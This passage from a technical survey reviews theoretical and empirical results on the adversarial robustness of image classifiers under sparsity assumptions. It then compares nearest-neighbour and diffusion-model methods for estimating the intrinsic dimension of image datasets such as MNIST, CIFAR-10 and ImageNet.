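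| Source | MNIST task | ε | Coefficients kept | Accuracy under attack, no filter | Accuracy under attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marzi and colleagues | 3 or 7, linear classifier | 0.125 | 2% | 0% | 94.62% |
| Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, longer paper | 3 or 7, linear classifier | 0.1 | 2% | 0.25% | 95.37% |
| Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, short paper | Ten digits, convolutional network | 0.25 | 3% | 8.87% | 84.04% |
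| Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, longer paper | Ten digits, convolutional network | 0.2 | 3.5% | 5.12% | 61.04% |

The last row has a smaller budget than the row above it but much lower accuracy with the filter. The longer paper used stronger attacks, including one that started from 100 random points and repeatedly re-estimated which patterns the filter would keep. Even stronger attacks might lower the accuracy further. Filtering reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly, from 99.31% to 98.97%.

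Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also checked how many of the patterns kept by the filter changed under attack. For most images, few did, and the overlap between the patterns kept before and after the attack was almost the same whether or not the attack succeeded. Most of the successful attacks therefore probably worked through the kept patterns rather than by changing which patterns the filter kept.

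All these experiments used MNIST. Schmidt and colleagues' thresholding layer also helped on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, so success on MNIST is weak evidence that a method will work on colour photographs.

### Sparsity and the number of examples

The filter analysis takes the classifier as given and does not consider the number of training examples. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) does consider it, for the problem of predicting a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. The inputs are Gaussian, and an attacker may change them by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. The aim is to estimate the coefficients that give the lowest average squared error under attack.

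The theorems give minimax bounds, which are the smallest error that any method can guarantee across all problems of a given kind. Without sparsity, the squared error in estimating d coefficients from n examples is at least of order d/n. If only s of the true coefficients are nonzero, the d/n term becomes s(1 + log(d/s))/n, plus a term for estimating the correlations between inputs. With d = 784 and s = 24, the numerator drops from 784 to about 108, so reducing this part of the error to a given level takes about a seventh as many examples, ignoring constants.

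The correlation term does not grow with d if correlations fade quickly enough between inputs far apart in the list. It shrinks more slowly than 1/n, but both labelled and unlabelled examples reduce it. This term is why robust regression can be harder than ordinary regression. If the labels have no noise, ordinary regression can recover the coefficients exactly from enough examples, but the robust solution still depends on correlations that the learner has to estimate.

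Xing and colleagues showed that a two-step method attains the sparse rate under mild conditions. It first estimates the ordinary coefficients with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero by penalising the sum of their absolute values. It then adjusts the estimates for the attack. In a simulation with 300 inputs, 200 examples, 10 nonzero coefficients, known correlations and ε = 1, the robust error was 0.99 with the Lasso and 2.71 with ordinary least squares. The lowest possible error was 0.78, and always predicting zero gave 1.89.

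Adversarial training under ℓ∞ attacks favours sparse coefficients without a separate penalty, because the attacker's gain is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) shows this, and *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) reports that such training is statistically optimal in high-dimensional regression.

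In these regression results, sparsity instead describes the rule that connects inputs with labels. The Gaussian inputs of Xing and colleagues are not sparse at all. Wavelet measurements of photographs therefore cannot test this condition. A test on images would have to check whether a few pixels or patterns determine the class.

### Classifiers that compute a sparse description

A basis chosen in advance may suit a dataset poorly. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, analysed classifiers that learn a dictionary D of p patterns together with the weights of a linear classifier. For each image x, an encoder finds the coefficients z that minimise

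½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the sum of absolute coefficients, which leaves most of them at zero. The linear classifier then takes z as its input.

The main condition concerns patterns that the encoder leaves out. When the encoder's objective is at its minimum, every pattern in use has an inner product of exactly ±λ with the remaining error x − Dz. A pattern whose inner product lies between −λ and λ, far from both, is far from being used. For a chosen s, the encoder gap τ is the largest value for which at least p − s patterns have inner products at least τ away from ±λ. If τ exceeds 2ε, no perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can bring any of those p − s patterns into use.

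Since s can be larger than the number of patterns in use, a few close competitors do no harm, unlike in the filter. The condition also allows images that are only approximately sparse. When it holds, the perturbation moves the coefficients by at most ε/√(1 − η), where η is below 1 and is small if any s patterns in the dictionary are nearly perpendicular. The label of a correctly classified image therefore cannot change if

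ε ≤ min(τ/2, ρ√(1 − η)/c).

Here ρ is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the next best, and c is the largest distance between any two classes' weight vectors.

Sulam and colleagues found positive encoder gaps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with learned dictionaries. On 200 MNIST test images, the share that was both correctly classified and certified was comparable to that from randomized smoothing. The gap cannot exceed λ, so the two models they tested, with λ at 0.2 and 0.3, cannot have certificates beyond 0.10 and 0.15 when images are scaled to length at most 1. Raising λ increases this limit but makes the descriptions cruder. Sulam and colleagues did not report certified accuracy for CIFAR-10, where a positive gap alone does not ensure that the linear classifier has a useful margin.

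They also bounded the difference between robust error on the training data and on new data. The main term is of order √(dp/n), up to logarithmic factors. The attacker adds only a smaller term of order (1 + ε)²/n, so the bound is almost the same as for ordinary learning if the encoder gap exceeds 2ε. But the main term depends on the size of the dictionary, not on the number of patterns per image. With the 256 patterns of the MNIST models, dp is about 200,000, more than three times the number of training images, so the bound is too weak to be informative.

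### Two-layer networks trained on sparse data

An ordinary network has no filter or encoder, so it has to learn to ignore small coefficients. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, asked whether training achieves this. In their model, an image is a weighted sum of about K patterns from an unknown orthonormal dictionary, plus noise. The image typically has length about 1, and its nonzero coefficients are at least 1/√K. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the coefficients, with weights of similar size for all patterns in the dictionary.

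A linear classifier has to respond to all d patterns. Its weight vector has length about √d and its typical score is about 1, so a perturbation of ℓ2 length about 1/√d can change the label. A classifier that ignores every coefficient below 1/(2√K) responds to only about K patterns at a time. An attacker needs a perturbation of length about 1/√K, either to shift the score through those patterns or to push the coefficient of an unused pattern over the threshold. For d = 784 and K = 24, the two lengths are about 0.04 and 0.20, ignoring constants.

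Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network does not find the robust solution, even with unlimited data and weight decay. Many hidden units learn one pattern almost correctly but also pick up a small multiple, of order K/d, of every other pattern. A sparse image contains few of these other patterns, so the additions barely affect its score, but a perturbation that contains a little of every pattern activates all the additions at once. Adversarial training removes them by changing the weights only slightly, which makes the network robust to perturbations of length close to 1/√K.

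The weakness that Melamed and colleagues found on flat subspaces came from random starting weights that remained after training. Here, gradient descent creates the harmful component, because the sum of all patterns is slightly correlated with the label. Even a network that started from the correct patterns would acquire this component, so smaller starting weights would not help.

In CIFAR-10 experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li fixed the early layers of a 34-layer network at adversarially trained values and trained the later layers normally. Robust accuracy was still 0%. They also reconstructed test images from about 4% of the features in the first layer of another adversarially trained network. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that the coefficients have the required sizes. The theorem allows at most d^0.499 patterns per image, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10, or 1.8% of a dictionary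 with 3,072 patterns. It also assumes that the number of training examples is an unspecified power of d, so it does not show how much sparsity reduces the amount of data needed.

### Conditions to check on images

The three results about sparse images require different kinds of sparsity.

| Condition | Marzi and colleagues | Sulam and colleagues | Allen-Zhu and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or approximate sparsity | Exact, with K much smaller than d | Approximate is enough | About K patterns with K at most d^0.499, plus noise |
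| Basis or dictionary | Known and orthonormal, with compact patterns against an informed attacker | Learned, with any s patterns close to perpendicular | Unknown and orthonormal in the main proof, with compact patterns for ℓ∞ attacks |
| Size of coefficients | Smallest nonzero coefficient above 2Mε | No minimum, but the classifier needs a sufficient margin | Nonzero coefficients at least 1/√K for images of length about 1 |
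| Patterns the attacker cannot bring into use | All those outside the top K, which follows from the size of the coefficients | At least p − s, with an encoder gap above 2ε | Nearly all unused patterns, because noise and perturbation stay below the threshold |
| Relation to the label | Random linear weights | Linear in the coefficients | Linear in the coefficients, with every pattern about equally important |

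## Dimension measured from nearest neighbours

Several theorems about low-dimensional data depend on the intrinsic dimension k, the number of directions in which the data vary. Nobody can count these directions by inspecting photographs, so researchers estimate k, usually from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours in the dataset. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this kind of estimator to seven image datasets and got values between 7 and 43. In tests on data of known dimension, such estimators work well for simple shapes of up to about ten dimensions but usually underestimate higher dimensions.

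### How neighbour distances depend on dimension

If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of other points within that radius. The number quadruples on a flat sheet and grows eightfold in a solid block. In k dimensions, the number of points within radius r grows in proportion to r^k. This holds however many pixels each image has, as long as the data surface is nearly flat and evenly covered over the distance r.

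Levina and Bickel turned this fact into an estimator in 2004. Let T_1, T_2, …, T_m be the distances from an image to its m nearest neighbours, closest first. The other m − 1 neighbours lie evenly scattered inside the ball that the mth neighbour marks out, so each has a chance of u^k of lying within a fraction u of the radius T_m. The logarithm of T_m divided by that neighbour's distance therefore exceeds t with probability e^(−kt). This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/k. The average of the m − 1 logarithms estimates 1/k, and its reciprocal estimates k:

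k̂(x) = (m − 1) / [log(T_m/T_1) + log(T_m/T_2) + … + log(T_m/T_(m−1))].

For example, an image might have its three nearest neighbours at distances 8.0, 8.5 and 9.0. The logarithms of 9.0/8.0 and 9.0/8.5 are 0.118 and 0.057. Their average is 0.087, so the local estimate is about 11.4. If the third neighbour were at 9.2, the estimate would be 9.1.

Because local estimates are this sensitive, they have to be combined over many images. Levina and Bickel took their plain average. MacKay and Ghahramani pointed out in 2005 that it is better to average the logarithms over all n images first and take the reciprocal once:

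k̂ = n(m − 1) / Σ_i Σ_j log(T_m(x_i)/T_j(x_i)),

where i runs over the images and j from 1 to m − 1. Local estimates of 5 and 20 have a plain average of 12.5, but the corrected formula gives 8. The difference matters most when m is small, because near-ties between distances then produce a few enormous local estimates. With three neighbours per image, the plain average comes out at twice the true dimension even on ideal data.

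TwoNN, a method from 2017, estimates dimension using only the ratio of each image's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. In k dimensions, a share 1 − x^(−k) of the images has a ratio below x, and TwoNN finds the k that best fits the ratios across the dataset. Two neighbours span a smaller region than twenty, so curvature and uneven coverage distort the estimate less. But the ratios approach 1 in high dimensions. The median ratio is 2^(1/k), which is 1.41 when k is 2, 1.023 when k is 30 and 1.007 when k is 100. To tell 30 dimensions from 100, TwoNN must therefore distinguish a typical difference in distance of 2.3% from one of 0.7%.

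### Estimates for image datasets

Pope and colleagues used the corrected formula with 3 to 20 neighbours. For large datasets such as ImageNet, they averaged over a random sample but searched the whole dataset for each image's neighbours.

| Dataset | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, with 100 classes) | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
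| CelebA (faces) | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

The highest dimension estimate for ImageNet is only about 0.03% of its 150,528 pixel values. The order of the datasets stays almost the same when the number of neighbours changes, but CelebA moves from below CIFAR-100 to above it, although Pope and colleagues state that the order does not depend on that number.

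The rise from left to right is odd, because on ideal data the average logarithm is 1/k for every m and the columns should agree. Most of the rise disappears if each estimate is divided by (m − 2)/(m − 1), which is a half for three neighbours and 0.95 for twenty. CIFAR-10 then comes out between 26 and 28 in every column, MNIST between 13 and 15, and ImageNet between 45 and 52. The software would produce this factor if it divided by m − 2, a standard correction for the plain average, and then also applied the correction of MacKay and Ghahramani. Pope and colleagues do not mention doing this, so it is only a guess from the pattern of the numbers. If it is right, the low ends of the usual ranges are due more to the arithmetic than to the images.

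Other methods give estimates that differ much more widely. Pope and colleagues also tried TwoNN, GeoMLE (which extends the Levina and Bickel method to correct for curvature and uneven density) and a method based on path lengths through a network of neighbouring images.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levina and Bickel, corrected, m = 5 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 21 |
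| GeoMLE | 25 | 21 | 93 | 96 |
| TwoNN | 15 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Path lengths | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

For CIFAR-10, the highest estimate is almost fourteen times the lowest. TwoNN also estimates a much higher dimension for MNIST than for CIFAR-100. Pope and colleagues treat this as a reason to doubt TwoNN, because it contradicts both intuition and the other estimators. Their suspicion is reasonable, but if a method is chosen partly because it ranks MNIST lower, its estimates are not independent evidence that MNIST has the lower dimension.

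The same method can also give different answers in different studies. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, ran TwoNN on single classes and got about 26 each for CIFAR-10 birds and cats, compared with 11 for the whole dataset in the earlier study. Some of this gap could arise because these two classes are unusually varied, but probably not most of it.

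### Generated images with a known limit on dimension

Pope and colleagues tested their choice of estimator on realistic images whose intrinsic dimension has a known upper bound. They generated the images with BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns a list of 128 random numbers into an image. They fixed most of these numbers at zero and let the rest vary. The network consists of linear steps and ReLU units, which cannot add dimensions, so if only 10 numbers vary, the images have an intrinsic dimension of at most 10.

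For pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, the Levina and Bickel estimates settled around 10 as the number of images grew. On the same images, GeoMLE and TwoNN gave values much too high, and the path-length method gave values much too low. This was the main reason for preferring the Levina and Bickel method.

However, the number of free inputs is only an upper limit on the dimension, because the generator may ignore some inputs, or several may have the same effect on the picture. For some other classes, including coffee, the estimates stayed below 10 for every number of neighbours. The test cannot determine whether the estimates were too low or those images varied in fewer than 10 directions.

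A second test used 10,000 basenji images and between 2 and 128 free inputs.

| Free inputs | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 27.1 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 28.7 | 32.1 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 28.5 | 31.7 | 31.3 |

With 8 free inputs, estimates of 11 or more are certainly too high. With 64 and 128 free inputs, the estimates are both about 30, and with 32 they are only slightly lower. An estimate near 30 from 10,000 images is therefore compatible with a wide range of true dimensions. The estimator also levels off on data whose dimension is known, although the plateau here would be correct if the generator effectively used only about 30 of its 128 inputs.

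Pope and colleagues provided such data, for a different purpose, by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images. The noise varied independently in a chosen number of directions, so the altered dataset had at least that many dimensions. With 256 noise directions, the estimates for 3 to 5 neighbours were 20 to 28. These were only about 7 higher than the estimates for the original images (13 to 21), and well below the true dimension of at least 256.

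If each value of this noise is uniform between 0 and 1, two independent samples in 256 directions typically differ by an ℓ2 distance of √(256/6), or about 6.5, which is thirteen times the usual ℓ2 budget for attacks on CIFAR-10. A nearest-neighbour estimate can therefore miss variation in hundreds of directions, even when that variation is large compared with an adversarial perturbation.

### Why the estimates run low

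The estimator assumes that the neighbours are close enough for the data surface to look flat and evenly covered. In high dimensions, no realistic dataset is large enough for this. The expected number of images within distance r of a given image is proportional to n × r^k. Setting this equal to m shows that the distance to the mth neighbour shrinks only as n^(−1/k), so halving it takes 2^k times as many images. That is about a thousand times as many if k is 10, and 67 million times as many if k is 26, the highest estimate for CIFAR-10. With k at 26, even the 300 million synthetic images that Bartoldson and colleagues used for robust training would bring neighbours only about 28% closer than they are in the original 50,000.

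When neighbours are far apart, a ball that reaches the mth neighbour covers a large part of the dataset and extends beyond its edge, where there are no images. The number of images within distance r therefore grows more slowly than r^k, and the estimate falls. Most of a high-dimensional region is near its edge. In a 70-dimensional cube, only about 0.06% of the points are more than 5% of the side length from every face.

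*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 estimators on standard synthetic shapes, including this cube. The Levina and Bickel estimator put its dimension between 35 and 43, depending on the settings and the number of points. With 1,250 points and settings that suited the benchmark as a whole, the estimate was 36.9. Going from 625 to 5,000 points raised the best estimate from 37.8 to 43.2. The formula predicts this slow rise, because eight times as many points in 70 dimensions bring neighbours only 3% closer.

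The shortfall is smaller in lower dimensions. On a 20-dimensional cube-like region the estimates were 15 to 17, and on a 10-dimensional sphere they were 9 to 10. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) likewise found that both this estimator and TwoNN underestimate the dimension of spheres of 10 to 40 dimensions, and that the shortfall grows with the dimension.

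One remedy is to calibrate an estimator on simulated data. Ong and colleagues take the logarithm of the logarithm of the ratio between each point's first two neighbour distances, average it over the dataset, and convert the average into a dimension with a formula fitted to Gaussian samples of the same size. The method was accurate on the spheres and gave higher values than TwoNN on MNIST digits and CIFAR-100. For these image datasets, however, they fitted the formula on dimensions from 10 to 40, so it is not calibrated for much higher dimensions.

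They also checked the result with autoencoders, networks that compress each image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. For single MNIST digits, they tried lists of 13 to 31 numbers. The average reconstruction error was 0.0143 when the list length matched the TwoNN estimate and 0.0119 when it matched the new estimate, and longer lists did not reduce it further. This is decent evidence that TwoNN is too low on MNIST, but weaker evidence that the new estimate is right, since a small network may stop improving for reasons unrelated to the data.

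DANCo, an older method, compares the distances to neighbours and the angles between them with those in simulated balls of each possible dimension. When Binnie and colleagues tested it on the 70-dimensional cube, it estimated the dimension at 68 to 71. But a cube is similar to a ball, and they warn that this kind of correction can cause large errors on data unlike the simulated shapes.

Huang and colleagues, for example, generated 70-dimensional Gaussian data and multiplied each point by its own random factor, much as photographs differ in contrast. DANCo's estimate fell to 22.8, then returned to 71.9 when they divided the factors out. Points with small factors lie closer to everything else, so they turn up as neighbours too often, which changes the angles DANCo measures.

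Real photographs show a similar effect. DANCo estimated the dimension of ImageNet koala images at 24.9 before Huang and colleagues equalised each image's brightness and contrast, and at 72.2 afterwards. Equalising cannot add directions of variation, and it removes up to two, so the increase must come from the method's response to contrast. A modified version of DANCo that is less sensitive to this problem gave a smaller but still substantial increase, from 45.0 to 70.0.

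### Noise, curvature and uneven variation

Noise usually raises estimates because it spreads the data slightly in every direction of the ambient space, and the shortest distances change most. Ong and colleagues compare estimates for 2,500 points on a six-dimensional sphere of radius 1, placed in 11 dimensions. Without noise, TwoNN gives 5.9. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate raises this to 8.6, and noise of 0.1 raises it to 10.2. The Levina and Bickel estimator, which used more neighbours, gives 5.9, 5.9 and 8.0 at the same three noise levels.

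Sensor noise affects every pixel value in a photograph separately, so a set of noisy photographs strictly has as many dimensions as each photograph has pixel values. A lower figure describes the set only at distances larger than the noise. The number of images and neighbours determines which distances an estimate describes, and researchers seldom choose these distances deliberately. The upward error from noise and the downward error from too few images can partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to do so exactly.

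Curvature alone seems to be a smaller problem for the Levina and Bickel estimator. On curved two-dimensional surfaces, Binnie and colleagues found only a slight tendency to underestimate as curvature grew, while methods that fit a flat patch to the neighbours were affected more. Higher-dimensional surfaces that are both curved and unevenly covered are harder. For one such ten-dimensional surface in a 40-dimensional space, the Levina and Bickel estimates were between 6.0 and 7.3. Binnie and colleagues found no estimator that worked satisfactorily on curved data above six dimensions.

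The estimator doesn't always err in the same direction. It overestimated the dimension of a 12-dimensional curved surface at most settings, and also overestimated that of the set of rotations in four dimensions, a six-dimensional surface without an edge. Multiplying an image estimate by a standard factor therefore can't correct it.

*HomID* (Das, Iosue and Albert, 2025) tests estimators on surfaces that bend more in some directions than in others. Each surface has the same density and the same shape around every point, so neither uneven coverage nor an edge can explain an error. Six widely used estimators, including TwoNN and DANCo, did worse on four of the five families of surfaces than on earlier benchmarks. Stretching ordinary spheres unevenly also made the estimates worse. Image data almost certainly vary unevenly too, because a change in lighting alters a photograph far more than a slight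 change in the shape of an ear does.

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, describe a more encouraging theorem. For surfaces of limited curvature, the best possible method's chance of getting the dimension wrong falls exponentially with the number of points. But the rate contains unspecified constants, so we cannot tell from the theorem whether 50,000 images are enough. The theorem also assumes that the points lie exactly on the surface.

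### Which uses hold up

The estimates do show that photographs differ greatly from random pixels. When Pope and colleagues added noise in 2,560 directions to CIFAR-10, the estimates rose from between 13 and 21 to between 136 and 197. The estimates for the noisy images are far too low, but they are still much higher than those for the originals. At the distances between neighbours, the photographs vary with comparable strength in many fewer directions than the noisy images do.

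Rankings of datasets are also fairly reliable if the method and number of neighbours are the same and the number of images is similar. Pope and colleagues tested this with FONTS, a set of letter images to which they applied up to four kinds of change, such as rotation and scaling. With five neighbours, the estimated dimension rose with each added change, from 3.2 with none to 9.4 with all four.

ImageNet still had the highest estimated intrinsic dimension, at 15 to 22, when Pope and colleagues compared pairs of classes from four datasets with all images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST followed, in that order. A pair of ImageNet classes has about 2,600 training images, compared with 10,000 for a pair from CIFAR-10, so any bias from sample size should have lowered ImageNet's figure.

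Rankings are less reliable when datasets have similar estimates, or when the estimator has levelled off, as it did between 64 and 128 free inputs. They can also depend on the method. Besides the TwoNN result for MNIST, Huang and colleagues found that the original DANCo gives a slightly higher estimate for the digit 3 in MNIST (20.4) than for CIFAR-10 birds (18.8). Their modified version reverses the order, with 20.2 for the digit 3 and 34.0 for birds.

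The absolute values are not accurate enough to use in the theorems. Li and colleagues' lower bound on the size of a robust network has k/2 as an exponent, so an estimate of k that is ten times too low makes the exponent ten times too small. The example from Javanmard and Mehrabi is less sensitive to k under ℓ2 perturbations. Its data have scale √(d/k), and at CIFAR-10's ambient dimension, the best classifier's robust error under a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1 is 2.8% if k is 26 and 4.4% if k is 256. In the ℓ∞ norm, however, the same increase in k reduces the tolerable perturbation budget by a factor of about three.

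An error of that size is possible. Huang and colleagues cite estimates of 66 to 152 for single MNIST digits from methods based on diffusion models, five to ten times the usual nearest-neighbour figure for the whole dataset. Even a correct value of k would not measure the scale of the data, which Javanmard and Mehrabi's condition depends on. The Levina and Bickel formula uses only ratios of distances, so multiplying every pixel value by ten would leave its estimate unchanged but would make a perturbation of fixed size ten times smaller relative to the data.

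## Dimension measured with generative models, and why the figures disagree

Nearest-neighbour estimates tend to be too low because the images in a dataset are far apart. A generative model learns the distribution of images from the whole dataset, and researchers can then examine that distribution at distances much shorter than the gaps between neighbouring images. On MNIST, this approach gives an intrinsic dimension of about 100 or more, compared with about 13 from nearest neighbours.

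### Counting the directions that lead back to the data

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove random noise from images. It learns the score, a vector at each point in pixel space that points in the direction in which the log-density of noisy images rises fastest and whose length is the rate of increase. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) use the score to estimate intrinsic dimension in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*.

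Suppose data lie on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, and add Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation σ. The density of the noisy points falls steeply with distance from the sheet but changes slowly along it. At distance h from the sheet, the score has a component of length h/σ² pointing straight back to it, which dominates when σ is small. The scores therefore all point along a single line, and subtracting this one direction from the three ambient dimensions leaves 2, the dimension of the sheet. Stanczuk and colleagues proved that the score also points straight back to a curved surface as the noise shrinks, provided the data lie exactly on the surface and leave no part of it empty.

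To apply this to an image with d pixel values, Stanczuk and colleagues make 4d slightly noisy copies of it and compute the score at each copy. A singular value decomposition then measures how strongly the scores vary in each of d perpendicular directions. If the intrinsic dimension is k, then d − k of the singular values should be large and the other k close to zero. They place the boundary at the largest drop between consecutive values. The estimate of k varies from image to image, and they report the highest.

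They tested this normal-bundle method on synthetic data of known dimension, including images of squares and images of blurred blobs.

| Data | True dimension | Normal-bundle method | Nearest neighbours, m = 5 | Nearest neighbours, m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere in 100 ambient dimensions | 50 | 51 | 35.5 | 34.0 |
| Squares | 20 | 22 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Squares | 100 | 100 | 37.7 | 34.4 |
| Blobs | 20 | 21 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
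| Blobs | 100 | 98 | 39.7 | 35.3 |
| MNIST | unknown | 152 | 14.1 | 13.3 |

The MNIST figure of 152 is the estimate for the digit 9, the highest of the ten digits' estimates. The lowest is 66, for the digit 1. Comparing 152 with 13 overstates the disagreement, because 152 is a maximum over images and 13 is an average, but even 66 is far above 13.

As a check, Stanczuk and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress MNIST images into number lists of various lengths. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at the lengths given by nearest-neighbour estimates, and levelled off near the normal-bundle estimate. This supports a dimension well above 13 but does not determine its value. The autoencoders that Ong and colleagues trained on single digits stopped improving at fewer than 31 numbers. The length at which the error levels off evidently depends on the network and its training, and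 Stanczuk and colleagues trained theirs for 36 hours at each length. The error also doesn't stop falling at a definite length, because a longer list can always capture slightly finer detail.

### Measuring how density falls as noise spreads

*A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) introduces a faster method, FLIPD, which estimates dimension from the rate at which the density at an image falls as the noise increases. In the paper's comparison, FLIPD takes 0.13 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image, while the normal-bundle method takes about 11 seconds.

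Take data spread evenly along a line in three-dimensional space. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise spreads the probability twice as far in each of the two directions perpendicular to the line, so the density on the line falls to a quarter. Along the line the density does not change, because the noise brings in as much probability from neighbouring points as it carries away. For a k-dimensional surface in d dimensions, doubling the noise divides the density on the surface by 2^(d − k). In terms of logarithms,

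k ≈ d + ∂ log p_σ(x) / ∂ log σ,

where p_σ is the density after adding noise of standard deviation σ. Earlier versions of this idea needed a separate generative model for each noise level. Kamkari and colleagues showed that the score s of one diffusion model is enough:

k̂(x) = d + σ² (∇·s(x) + ‖s(x)‖²).

The divergence ∇·s(x) adds up how fast each component of the score changes along its own axis. On a flat, evenly covered surface, the score is zero and each of the d − k perpendicular directions contributes −1/σ² to the divergence, so the formula returns exactly k.

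Kamkari and colleagues proved that the method is correct for flat surfaces. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, extended the proof to curved surfaces and to collections of separate surfaces with different dimensions. They also proved that

k = lim_{r → 0} ∂ log P(r) / ∂ log r,

where P(r) is the probability that a random image falls within distance r of x. This is the r^k growth law behind the nearest-neighbour estimators. With unlimited data, a perfect network and vanishingly small distances, both kinds of method would therefore give the same answer. The disagreement on real images must come from the finite distances at which researchers apply the methods, the limited number of images, or errors in the networks. Tempczyk, Garncarek and colleagues (2024), in *A Wiener Process Perspective on Local Intrinsic Dimension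 Estimation Methods*, analyse how the errors of such estimators depend on the density of the data when the assumptions fail.

FLIPD needs a noise level small enough for the theory to apply but large enough for the network to be reliable. To choose one, Kamkari and colleagues plot the estimate against the noise level and look for a knee, the point where the curve flattens. This often worked well on synthetic data. For 900-dimensional Gaussian data in 1,000 ambient dimensions, FLIPD's average estimate was 890, while the Levina and Bickel method gave 81. But FLIPD can also overestimate, as it did when it gave 136 for 100-dimensional data in 1,000 ambient dimensions.

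With fully connected networks, which ignore how the pixels are arranged, the average estimates were about 130 for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST. When Kamkari and colleagues switched to U-Nets, the convolutional networks that most image diffusion models use, the curves had either no knee or a knee at a negative dimension, which is impossible, even though the U-Nets generated better-looking images. They suspect that U-Nets remove noise well from fine detail and less well from broad patterns, but they did not test this. On CIFAR-10 the fully connected network generated poor images, so they used U-Nets and gave up on finding the noise level automatically.

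### Errors that grow with the number of pixels

FLIPD subtracts the contributions of all the perpendicular directions from d. CIFAR-10 may have about 3,000 of these directions. If the network underestimates each contribution by 1%, the errors add up to 30 dimensions, which is more than the nearest-neighbour estimate for CIFAR-10.

Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, avoids this accumulation by counting directions instead of adding up their contributions. The method, LHSD, looks at how the score changes as one moves away from the image. The rate of change, λ, is about 1/σ² in directions that lead off the surface and close to zero in directions along it. Each direction is counted with weight

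1 / (1 + (|λ|σ²/0.1)⁴).

Each direction along the surface gets a weight near 1, while each perpendicular direction gets about 0.0001. So 3,000 perpendicular directions add only 0.3 to the estimate, and a 1% error in each barely changes it.

Osada compared the methods on a synthetic mixture of curved surfaces with 10, 80 and 200 dimensions, set in 3,072 ambient dimensions, the same number as CIFAR-10. The average error was 5 for LHSD, 1,241 for FLIPD and 2,986 for the normal-bundle method, which estimated a dimension close to 3,072 at almost every point. Kamkari and colleagues also found that the normal-bundle method overestimated dimension in some of their tests. For 30-dimensional Gaussian data in 100 dimensions, its estimate was 82 with the largest-drop rule but 30.0 with a different rule for separating large singular values from small ones. The accurate results of Stanczuk and colleagues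 therefore depend on details of the model and the cut-off.

Not all neighbour-based methods fail in high dimensions. Kamkari and colleagues tested ESS, which uses the angles between neighbours, on 900-dimensional data and got average estimates of 897 to 899 with 1,000 neighbours. Osada used 200 neighbours and found average errors of about 825 for the same dimension, and reports that adding neighbours did not help. The two studies used different ambient dimensions, but it is unclear whether this explains the conflict.

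In *Energy Matching*, Balcerak, Amiranashvili and colleagues (2025) count flat directions with a different kind of generative model. It learns an energy function that is low where images are common, so they can measure the function's curvature at the image itself without adding noise. They count a direction as flat if the absolute curvature along it is below a threshold. They set this threshold by hand, at 10 for MNIST and 2 for CIFAR-10, and the count depends directly on it.

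For photographs, these newer methods mainly rank images and do not establish the average dimension of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. A common test is whether images with high estimates also have large PNG files, since PNG compresses simple images more. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation with file size is 0.82 for FLIPD, 0.89 for the normal-bundle method and 0.90 for the method of Balcerak and colleagues, compared with 0.33 for ESS. Estimates from the generative methods clearly increase with visual detail. But the rank correlation would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high, so it is not evidence that the dimensions are right.

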